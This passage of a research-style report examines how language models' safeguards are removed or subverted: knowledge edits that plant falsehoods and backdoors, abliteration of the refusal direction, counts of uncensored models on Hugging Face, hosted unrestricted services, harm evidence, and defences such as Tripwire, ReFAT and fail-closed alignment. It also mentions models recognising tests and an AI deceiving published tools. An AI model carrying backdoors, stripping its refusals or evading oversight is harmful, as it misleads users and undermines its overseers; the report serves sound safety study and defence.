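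Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that repeated edits disrupt the directions that a weight table amplifies most, which the model's general abilities depend on. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' ability through as many as 20,000 edits. Edits may damage safety training much sooner, since *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that even dozens can weaken it.

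These problems are serious for a company that wants to keep a model up to date, but much less so for someone who wants to plant a single false claim.

### When the victim is the user

Meng and colleagues warned in their original paper that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which argues that model editing poses serious safety risks, reviews experiments that have since done this in research models. Edits have planted false health claims and other misinformation, and they worked better for everyday claims than for obscure technical ones. Inserting a single sentence biased against one group could also make a model more biased about other groups. In simulated conversations among several models, falsehoods spread from edited models to unedited ones, although the experimenters had also trained the edited models to be persuasive.

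Editing can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model approves any loan application containing a secret phrase. In the experiments they review, edits planted backdoors with few resources and little effect on the model's other abilities, and some of the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describe how attackers can also plant backdoors by corrupting the training data. They also found that models can learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training.

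The victim of a planted fact or backdoor is a user who trusts the model, so the attacker has to get other people to use it. Someone who removes a model's refusals, by contrast, often wants to use the altered model themselves, and any victims are other people. Youssef and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone publishes a model that summarises news well but also contains a hidden political edit. They say model-sharing platforms do not verify how an uploader produced a model.

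Staying unnoticed also matters much more for a planted falsehood than for the removal of refusals. The first harmful request reveals that a model no longer refuses, whereas a planted falsehood appears only when someone asks about that subject, and even then it looks like an ordinary mistake. Youssef and colleagues think the most vulnerable people are those who never use the model themselves, such as the readers of an article that a journalist wrote with its help. The edit may still leave a trace in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify the edited layer.

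### The objections

The position paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Later work on malicious editing, including *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), cites it. Youssef and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument.

One objection is that editing ruins the model. The position paper replies that improved versions of ROME avoid the collapses that some single edits used to cause. This is reasonable for a handful of edits, and Yang and colleagues saw only minor effects on unrelated facts after single edits. But the paper's evidence that editing is precise includes a 99.8% success rate for ROME on a benchmark where Yang and colleagues later found much lower success under realistic conditions. Lower reliability may not stop an attacker, who can test an edit and try again if it fails. The shallowness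 of edits could be a bigger obstacle, because a user who asks a few follow-up questions might get contradictory answers.

Another objection is that most people use company-hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a company's own employees could alter its models. These points show that the exposed users include some whose mistakes would spread to other people, but they don't show that many users are exposed.

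The hardest objection to answer is that editing adds nothing new, since ordinary models already have biases and produce misinformation. Youssef and colleagues reply that a malicious edit can be more targeted, and that a test for systematic bias could miss one planted fact. This is a good answer if editing is compared with leaving the model unedited, but an attacker's real alternative is fine-tuning. The position paper describes fine-tuning as needing hundreds or thousands of examples where ROME needs one. Yet the fine-tuning method that Yang and colleagues tested also inserted one fact at a time, and did about as well as ROME.

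## Who could tamper with a model, and how often does it happen?

Someone who wants to alter a model needs access to its weights or activations. How they get that access largely determines what they can change and whom the change could hurt.

| Who | Access needed | What they could alter | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of an open-weight model | A downloaded copy and a computer that can run it | Every weight and activation in that copy | Mostly other people, if the user acts on harmful answers |
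| Someone who redistributes an altered copy | A downloaded copy and somewhere to publish it | The same, including planted facts and backdoors | People who trust the copy, and the victims of those who misuse it |
| Insider at an AI company | Permission to change the files that the company runs | The model that customers use | Customers and anyone who relies on their work |
| Thief with a company's weights | A stolen copy and a computer that can run it | Every weight and activation in the stolen copy | Mostly other people, as with an open-weight model |
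| Hosting provider | Control of the machines that run the model | The model, for all customers or only some | Customers, or other people if the provider sells a model without refusals |
| Attacker who reaches the memory of a running machine | A way to change stored numbers while the model runs | Some of the weights or activations, typically until the model is reloaded | Users of that machine |
| Customer with only a chat interface | An account | The text of the request | Other people, if clever wording produces harmful answers |

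The user of an open-weight model has the most freedom. Companies usually add separate filters for the requests their own models receive and the answers they give. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running a downloaded copy can easily disable these filters. A thief would have the same freedom with a stolen copy, but the company's customers would go on using the original. An employee who replaced the model file on the company's servers would change the model for every customer.

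Redistribution makes it harder to know what a model contains. Open-weight models often pass through several people, sometimes in different countries, who each modify them and publish the result. Casper and colleagues note that any one of them can add a backdoor, and that the number of people involved makes it hard to decide who is accountable for any harm.

A customer who has only a chat window cannot make these alterations directly. Subtracting a refusal direction requires running extra code between the model's layers or overwriting its weights, and both happen on the company's machines. Clever wording sometimes gets past a refusal, but it doesn't change the model for other users, and the company can train against the wording once it notices.

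### Counting altered models

Nobody knows how many people have altered a model on their own computer. The available counts cover only models that people publish, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Some of these tags, such as "uncensored", do not specify a method. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR report, counted only abliterated models and found over 6,000 in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, put the number at more than 5,000 in September and said there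 were none in 2023.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports two larger figures that also circulate widely: 8,608 repositories and 43,066,092 downloads up to 9 September 2025. A repository is a page that holds one or more versions of a model's files. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms in the names, tags and descriptions of models, then removed duplicates and models that do not generate text. The remaining repositories came from 1,303 accounts.

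The search terms included "uncensored" and "abliterated" but also "roleplay", which many people use for models that write interactive fiction, and Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases. The 8,608 repositories therefore contain models that *probably* had weaker safeguards, whether through direction-based removal or another method. More than half were in a format designed for home computers, and one account held 1,593 repositories. Many of the repositories are presumably repackaged copies of the same altered models.

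The download total is also an imprecise measure of how many people use the altered models. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of separate users, and someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each day may download it each time. Download counts were missing for 837 repositories. One ordinary model with seven billion parameters had 38.4 million downloads, and the altered models made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site. Models published by five accounts received 60.6% of the altered models' downloads.

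A different search method gave a higher count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started with a small set of known uncensored models and datasets, then used machine learning to find others through links such as shared training data. It identified over 11,000 uncensored models, one of which had more than 19 million installs. A single model that popular can account for most of the installs counted, so totals depend heavily on which models are included.

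| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 (published) | Models linked to known uncensored models or data | Over 11,000 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 terms, after filtering | 8,608 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | More than 6,500 |
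| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |

The table does not show a decline, because most of the rows use different definitions. NPR and NCITE both counted abliterated models, but "more than 5,000" is only a lower bound, and NCITE describes the number as steadily rising. The clearest evidence of growth is the tenfold increase since 2024 that NPR reports, which compares the number of abliterated models on one site at two dates. NPR also reports, from NCITE's research, that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways. If so, a technique that came out of interpretability research has become the most common way to produce a published model without refusals. But people were publishing uncensored models before the technique existed. Sokhansanj's data show an early rise in these models in mid-2023, a year before Arditi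 and colleagues described the refusal direction.

Download figures for individual abliterated models are smaller than the totals. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a model with about 216,000 downloads, one of the most downloaded from a popular publisher of altered models.

The labels mostly match what these models will do. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones. The study did not check whether the answers would have worked.

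### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts that break its content policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records a version of the policy dated 10 April 2025 on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Restricted material includes content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted there, and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

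An abliterated model does not clearly fall under this rule. Its maker may have removed its refusals only so that it would discuss medication or write a violent short story, but it will also write malicious code on request. Stokel-Walker says the difficulty is where to draw the line between an unrestricted tool and one intended for attacks.

Another clause seems harder to reconcile with such models. It requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading to minimise the risk that the content could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". Removing a model's refusals would normally increase that risk. However, ConductAtlas groups this clause with duties for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

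Hugging Face has been inconsistent in removing altered models. In early October 2026 it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had advertised the altered version for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other "unrestricted" or "abliterated" models on the site in November. One was another version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders also still offered models for offensive security work. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

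On this evidence, whether a platform removes a model may depend more on how the uploader describes it than on what it can do. Uploaders can easily avoid a rule enforced this way by changing the description. The rule may still have some value because it could make hacking models harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards themselves is different from a platform distributing such models on a mass scale. But a takedown doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

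### Altered models as a service

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which used to limit who could use an altered one. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a major service that sells access to models from many companies.

That has changed. Around the start of September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto released an altered version of GLM-5.3 that customers can use without downloading anything. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company says it located and removed the mechanism behind the model's refusals. This was not the company's first product, since its founder had announced the service on Product Hunt, a website for new software, by January. By October, at least one reseller was offering altered versions of GLM and a DeepSeek model from several hosting providers.

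The start-up's customers have only a chat or programming interface, so they cannot alter the model themselves, but the provider has already altered it for them. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes hardware as a logistical barrier that disappears as soon as someone with enough computing power decides to offer an altered model to others. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet.

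The company claims that only refusal has changed. Fafuła's results with share predictions make this doubtful as a general claim. The company may have avoided side effects in this particular model, but a customer would need to see tests of it to know.

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider of a hosted service can refuse some requests. This start-up says its models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. It could also identify dangerous customers and close their accounts. Hadley argues that companies hosting altered models at scale should carry out such checks. However, the start-up advertises that it keeps no record of requests or answers, which would make misuse much harder to investigate.

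Little in the United States compels it to do more. Gizmodo reports that the federal government's pre-release checks on models are voluntary and exempt open models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

### Legitimate reasons to remove refusals

Many people have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that does not refuse. Security professionals need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, but a model cannot reliably tell whether a request for attack code comes from a defender or a criminal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. The start-up's founder gave unpredictable refusals as a main reason for building the service, because a request might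 succeed with one model and fail with another, or fail after a small change in wording.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. Researchers also need altered models to study how refusal works. Others need them to produce training material for security software, as in the experiments by Carleo and colleagues.

Isaac and Gervais's results suggest that a security team with a weak model may gain little from removal. The team would still have to deal with the side effects.

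The developer of one popular removal tool also made a political argument, telling NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models from everyone except the powerful would entrench existing power. One can share this concern without accepting that every model should answer every request. For example, companies could offer verified professionals a version with fewer refusals, though the companies would still decide who counts as a professional.

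The same developer says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the Transformer report. The developer has no good way to know this, though it could well be true, because the software runs privately on other people's computers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks are at least as great as the benefits. Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, favours a middle course in which people can customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

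### Evidence of harm

The best-documented harm from altered open-weight models involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite these models as examples of fine-tuning for harmful purposes, which does not require locating a refusal mechanism.

Some image tools can be misused without alteration because they have no safeguards to remove, so better protection against abliteration would have made no difference to them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face and found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The report also found evidence of safeguards in only 3% of the tools it audited. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026),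 an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that seven of nine tools produced fake nude images without anyone having to bypass a safeguard.

There is evidence that criminals use altered text models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Its definition of "uncensored" covers several methods, including fine-tuning, so this is evidence that criminals want models that do not refuse, but it reveals little about how the models lost their refusals.

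Terrorism cases are more serious but even harder to connect to a particular method of tampering. Hadley reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The article does not say that any of them involved an abliterated model. Many plausibly involved ordinary chatbots, since NPR notes that people have used popular models with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence.

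In Hadley's own tests, the team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Around a third of the responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. Presenting a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two of the models had already lost their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing safeguards increased compliance, but a determined person could often get help from an unaltered model by lying about the purpose. The tests allowed only one attempt per request, so they probably understate how often lying would work.

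Reports that mention abliteration are mostly anecdotes. NPR describes several social media accounts whose owners said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography, which may have been legal. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended software for removing them. This exchange shows criminal interest in direction-based removal, but NPR does not report that anyone followed the advice. In a pro-ISIS chat room, a person claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, but it is unclear which kind of model the person used, or whether they used one at all.

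The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) makes the broader claim that extremists were increasingly turning to uncensored models, citing NCITE's latest findings. Members of Congress and their staff also tried such models themselves. At a demonstration in September, one staff member got step-by-step advice for an attack, asked whether to go ahead, and was told "Yes, you should" (NCITE published an account of the day). Hunter worries most about such encouragement, particularly for someone with few other social connections. The demonstration is good evidence of what an abliterated model will say and of why experts are concerned, but it was not a case of misuse.

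Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers are not hypothetical and cites Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. The model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions had been removed. These results suggest that an altered copy would comply with requests to help with a real attack and would sometimes be able to do so. However, these are laboratory results, and there would be no incident to count until someone used such a copy against a real target.

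Some researchers doubt that generative AI will transform terrorism, partly because terrorists tend to prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion, since an abliterated model on a private computer has all three qualities and requires no account that anyone could monitor. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it doesn't show that they already have, and an ordinary chatbot is cheaper and simpler.

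None of these accounts links a completed attack or fraud to a model whose refusals someone had removed by locating a direction. There is even less evidence of harm from planted facts, because the evidence that Youssef and colleagues reviewed came from experiments. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, because people run these models privately and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. A suspect who mentions an "uncensored" AI in a chat log could mean a fine-tuned model, an abliterated one or an ordinary chatbot with a misleading prompt. Investigators would usually need the model file to tell which, and preferably the original to compare it with.

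## Does interpretability give attackers anything new?

Even a confirmed attack with an abliterated model would not show that interpretability had made it possible, because the attacker could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Fine-tuning doesn't require knowing where refusal is in the model, and people were already removing refusals this way before anyone had described the refusal direction.

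### What fine-tuning already offered

Fine-tuning once meant adjusting every weight in a model, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each table of weights W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

h = Wx + BAx

Here x is the input to the table and h is the output. A condenses x into a short list of numbers, and B expands that list back to full length. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If the short list has ten numbers, A and B together contain 81,920 weights, about half a percent of that number.

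In October 2023, half a year before the refusal direction became public, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that fine-tuning could undo a 70-billion-parameter model's safety training for less than $200, including the training examples, on a single GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models). By July 2024, Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, had cut the computing cost for a newer model of that size to less than $2.50, and both fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction caused little loss on standard tests.

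Money was already not much of a barrier when direction removal arrived. The new method was also cheap, since according to Young it takes a few hundred prompts and one GPU. It mainly saves preparation. Standard fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers, which someone has to write or generate, whereas finding a direction needs only the requests.

Even that difference has shrunk. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper about defending open-weight models, lists a later fine-tuning method that needs only a single prompt and no example answer. Some removal software has also become more like ordinary training. Young reports that one open-source program now defaults to a method that optimises the weights without looking for a direction.

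### Damage, reliability and skill

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) altered Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, either by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful examples or by removing the refusal direction. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The team also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the answers. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the ratings, while fine-tuning typically lowered them by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

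Multiple-choice tests did not detect this damage, so comparisons that rely on them may make fine-tuning look less damaging than it is. The damage is the best evidence that locating refusal gives an attacker a better model than fine-tuning does. But this evidence comes from one small training set, and the advantage was smallest in the largest models, which matter most for misuse.

More careful fine-tuning does less damage to a model's abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, none of which removes a refusal direction. They tried 40 configurations for each combination of model and method, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly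 the model answered harmful requests. Tampering could push every model above 0.74. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it adjusted all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search sometimes ruined the model. One Qwen model's test score fell from 59% to 18%. An expert who can run and check dozens of attempts will avoid this, but a beginner might not even notice it. Direction removal can also go wrong. *Fool's Gold* cites research in which a poor choice of requests produced a direction that did not work, and some abliterated models have lost a good deal of mathematical ability.

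Isaac and Gervais also fine-tuned three small models to suppress refusals, mixing in ordinary examples to preserve other abilities. This raised compliance with misuse requests only to 0.27, compared with 0.47 after direction removal. Each model received ten requests, so the difference is six answers. Only training on security tasks made the models much better at them, so someone who wants a more skilled hacking assistant, not just a more willing one, will have to train the model anyway.

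### "I was wrong on that one"

Arditi and colleagues first announced the refusal direction in a forum post in April 2024. They wrote that they did not believe the method introduced new risks, because people already knew that cheap fine-tuning could remove safeguards.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the result improved on existing methods. Shah doubted that someone who had carefully tuned a fine-tuning run would still choose direction removal as the best technique. Another commenter replied that fine-tuning "can be a pain and expensive" and asked for evidence that fine-tuning was better. They were debating whether interpretability had achieved anything useful, but the same comparison determines how much it helps an attacker.

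Neel Nanda, who supervised the research, originally thought publishing was clearly fine, because anyone who cared enough to remove a model's refusals would fine-tune it, and with open models one such person could supply everyone else. Nanda later commented, "I was wrong on that one", because there turned out to be real demand. Nanda guessed that the method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and that other people had produced good software and tutorials for it. But Nanda still thought that altered open models would have been available anyway, and that the paper had made little difference to their availability.

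The first half of this argument, that people who wanted altered models would fine-tune them, has not held up. Abliterated models reportedly now outnumber those altered in other ways. Convenience is probably the reason, since a few dollars of computing time is too little to explain the difference. But the method's popularity doesn't show that it is technically better, since people may just use whichever method has the best instructions.

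The second half is more convincing. Uncensored models were already spreading in mid-2023, and other researchers were close to the same discovery. Software released with an earlier paper included a demonstration that got past a refusal by steering against a direction, although only for one request on one model. Someone would probably have published a reliable version soon.

Without publication, altered models would still have existed, but there might have been fewer of them, and if Dombrowski and colleagues are right about answer quality, some of the fine-tuned substitutes would have been worse. No one can count the models that people would have made instead. Publication most likely enabled more people to alter a model themselves and made the work slightly more convenient for those who already knew how to fine-tune.

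### Who benefits from publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) predicted this sort of effect in general terms. They argued that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Code and easy-to-use tools extend the zone to less skilled people. Shevlane and Dafoe also warned that a paper published without tools often prompts others to build them, as happened with the refusal direction.

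Whether publication helps defenders depends on whether they can fix the problem. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch to every user automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Open-weight models are more like locks, because a developer can train the next model differently but cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

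Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research will harm security more often in AI than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This has little to do with removing a model's refusals, so the comparison with locks is a better guide here than their overall conclusion.

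They also argue that researchers considering a risky publication should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse publishing because another group would soon have published the same thing. By that standard, Nanda's second argument is a poor justification for publishing, though it may be a good prediction of what would have happened without the paper. However, the framework leaves out the general benefits of open science, which for interpretability include letting outsiders check claims about how models work.

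In 2023, interpretability researchers debated on the forum LessWrong whether to publish their work. Most of the debate concerned the risk that understanding neural networks better would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe, rather than the risk of tampering. One commenter thought that published work on transformers had already inspired attempts at better architectures. Others replied that AI progress had come mostly from broad insights and trial and error, and that interpretability had contributed very little.

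The suggested compromise was to show work that might speed up AI progress to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. Nanda thought that the choice of research mattered more than whether to publish it, and that newcomers worried far too much. Stephen Casper, who later led the open-weight risk study described above, argued that work too risky to publish was often better left undone. Another participant said that secrecy holds tools back, because they improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults.

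A separate post by Marius Hobbhahn borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. Better ventilation, for example, protects people from viruses without teaching anyone how to make one. Hobbhahn argued that interpretability should likewise do more to make AI behave as intended than to make it more powerful. But Hobbhahn made an exception for detailed understanding of one specific phenomenon, which may have almost no defender's advantage. The refusal direction seems to fit that description. A critic was concerned that a dangerous AI trained on the whole internet would know about any published tool and could learn to deceive it.

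In both discussions, the feared outcome was faster AI progress or an AI that escaped control. They barely covered the case of someone downloading a model and removing its safeguards, so a conclusion about whether interpretability was safe to publish does not apply to tampering.

### Turning the same neurons to defence

Knowing how to switch off a model's refusals can also help a developer switch them on. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) switches refusal on to protect models against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a refusal.

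They ran each model on 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones and 200 exam questions, and looked for neurons that were reliably more active on the harmful requests. Some of those neurons might also matter for ordinary work, so the team calculated a ratio from each neuron's average activations:

ρ = (exam − harmless) / (harmful − harmless)

Suppose a neuron averages 1 on harmless requests and 5 on harmful ones. If it averages 2 on exam questions, ρ is 0.25, which is below the team's limit of 0.5, so the neuron stays on the list. If it averages 4, ρ is 0.75 and the team drops it. From the remaining neurons, the team kept those that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The larger version of the defence used about 2,500 neurons in the small models and 5,000 in the largest, or roughly 0.1–0.2% of the total in the Qwen models.

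Tripwire holds these neurons at their average activation for harmful requests while the model writes its answer. The later layers then receive a steady signal that the request is harmful, whatever its wording, and the model refuses. Doing this constantly would interfere with harmless requests, so a simple classifier first checks the same neurons and turns the intervention on only when a request looks harmful. A permanent version writes the fixed activations into the weights and has no classifier.

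The table gives percentages for the larger version. Attack success is an average over four kinds of jailbreak. The unprotected models refused none of the harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, with detector | Harmless prompts refused, with detector | Attack success, permanent | Harmless prompts refused, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 15.0 |
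| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 17.5 |

With the detector, attack success was at most 2.0%, the models' conversation scores fell by no more than about 5%, and answers took up to 15% longer. The permanent version stopped slightly more attacks, but it made a Llama model refuse almost a third of harmless prompts, which would be frustrating for users. Most of Tripwire's practical value therefore depends on the detector. The jailbreaks tested were all existing types, and an attacker who knew about the detector might find wording that it misses, in which case the intervention would never start.

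It is less clear that located neurons make the best detector. Zhao and colleagues compared Tripwire with four other ways of intervening in a model, but not with a dedicated classifier for harmful requests. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a trained classifier would usually be more accurate. Reading neurons may still work as a first check that adds little computation, because the model computes their activations anyway.

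### Auditing with the safeguards off

Developers can also use a model's internals to check things that its answers do not reveal, such as whether it has recognised a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Even refusal removal has a use in auditing. If a company tests only the finished model, a low score for dangerous capability may just mean that the model refused. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the capability available to a user as

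effective capability = accuracy × compliance

where accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. A model that answers 80% of these correctly but complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95%, it scores 0.76 with the same knowledge.

Most of the original Llama 3 models scored below 0.05 on biology regardless of size, so larger models looked no more dangerous than small ones. After the researchers removed the safeguards, scores rose with size. The measure is crude, because a model may answer multiple-choice questions well and still give poor practical advice. But the result shows why a developer should test an open-weight model without its refusals before releasing it. In 2025 the team found no public sign that leading developers were doing so thoroughly.

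Fine-tuning can serve the same purpose, but direction removal seems to disturb the model less, so the test more closely measures what the original could do. Isaac and Gervais note the further advantage that a laboratory can suppress refusals temporarily while the model runs, which avoids distributing altered weights.

### Public and secret weights

When a company keeps its weights secret, interpretability mostly helps the defence, because the company can read activations, run detectors and audit the model, while its customers cannot. Hossain and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model through the company's own service. Outsiders can therefore still use this older method, but research on the refusal direction adds little for attackers unless an insider misuses it or a thief steals the weights.

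Public weights let academic researchers find and test safety neurons without a company's permission. They also let a business that runs an open model for its customers install a defence like Tripwire, which should work about as well as it would in a closed model because the customers only send text. But someone who downloads the model to misuse it will leave the defence out. That person may also benefit from knowing where the safety neurons are, since the Tripwire paper cites earlier work that disabled refusals by removing them.

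Locating refusal also gives attackers a way around defences designed for the older method, fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning can still fail when someone alters the model without it. This helps attackers more than saving a few dollars does, because developers who want durable safeguards now have to protect them against both kinds of alteration.

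## Can safeguards be built so that they are hard to cut out?

Developers cannot patch open weights after release, so any protection has to be in the file that people download. It must withstand someone who can inspect the model, try many alterations and keep the one that works best. It must also leave the model useful, which rules out the easy solution of building a model that refuses everything.

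### Refusing without the refusal direction

If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, a developer can train the model to refuse while that direction is missing. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, called ReFAT. At each training step, ReFAT estimates the refusal direction from a random sample of requests and removes it from the activations for harmful requests. It then trains the model to refuse those requests anyway, so the model has to recognise harm from the remaining information.

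The removal differs slightly from the formula used earlier in the French example. Deleting the component along the unit vector u had noticeably damaged performance in early experiments, so the team reset it to m, its average value for harmless requests:

x' = x − u(u·x) + mu

A harmful request then looks harmless along u, while the rest of its activation stays the same.

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to stop jailbreaks. They found that four different kinds of jailbreak all pushed activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the usual value along that direction made the attacks ineffective. They could therefore train a model with the direction removed, which takes less computation than simulating many separate attacks. This method, called ReFAT, also protects against attacks that remove the direction itself. According to Young, it cut their success rate from 53% to 10%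 in Llama-3 8B.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a variant, DeepRefusal, that removes the direction only some of the time, at random places in the model. DeepRefusal computes the direction once, before training, because directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Young reports that this method cut attack success by about 95%.

A model trained in this way could learn a new refusal direction that is just as easy to remove. Young cites a study in which similar safety training moved one model's representation of refusal to an earlier layer without making it more complex.

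Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by repeating the process. They compare current models to a safety system that fails open, meaning that the loss of one part leaves everything unprotected. In each round of their method, the software finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing and adds it to a list. It then trains the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. The training minimises

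−log p(refusal | harmful request, all listed directions removed) + λ × drift

where drift measures how far the model's predictions for harmless requests have moved from the original's, and λ sets the balance. Each round forces the model to find another way to refuse.

The finished models had several directions that could each produce refusal independently. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. Jailbreaks change only the text of a request, so these results don't show how well the extra directions would hold up against someone who can edit the weights.

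### Spreading refusal over more words and neurons

Most models give short refusals in much the same words every time. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that such refusals produce a concentrated signal that is easy to find. They wanted to spread the signal out by teaching models to give longer refusals.

They collected 4,289 harmful requests and had another model answer each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for refusing. They fine-tuned three small models on these answers, along with 5,711 ordinary examples to preserve usefulness. The table shows percentages before and after removing the refusal direction.

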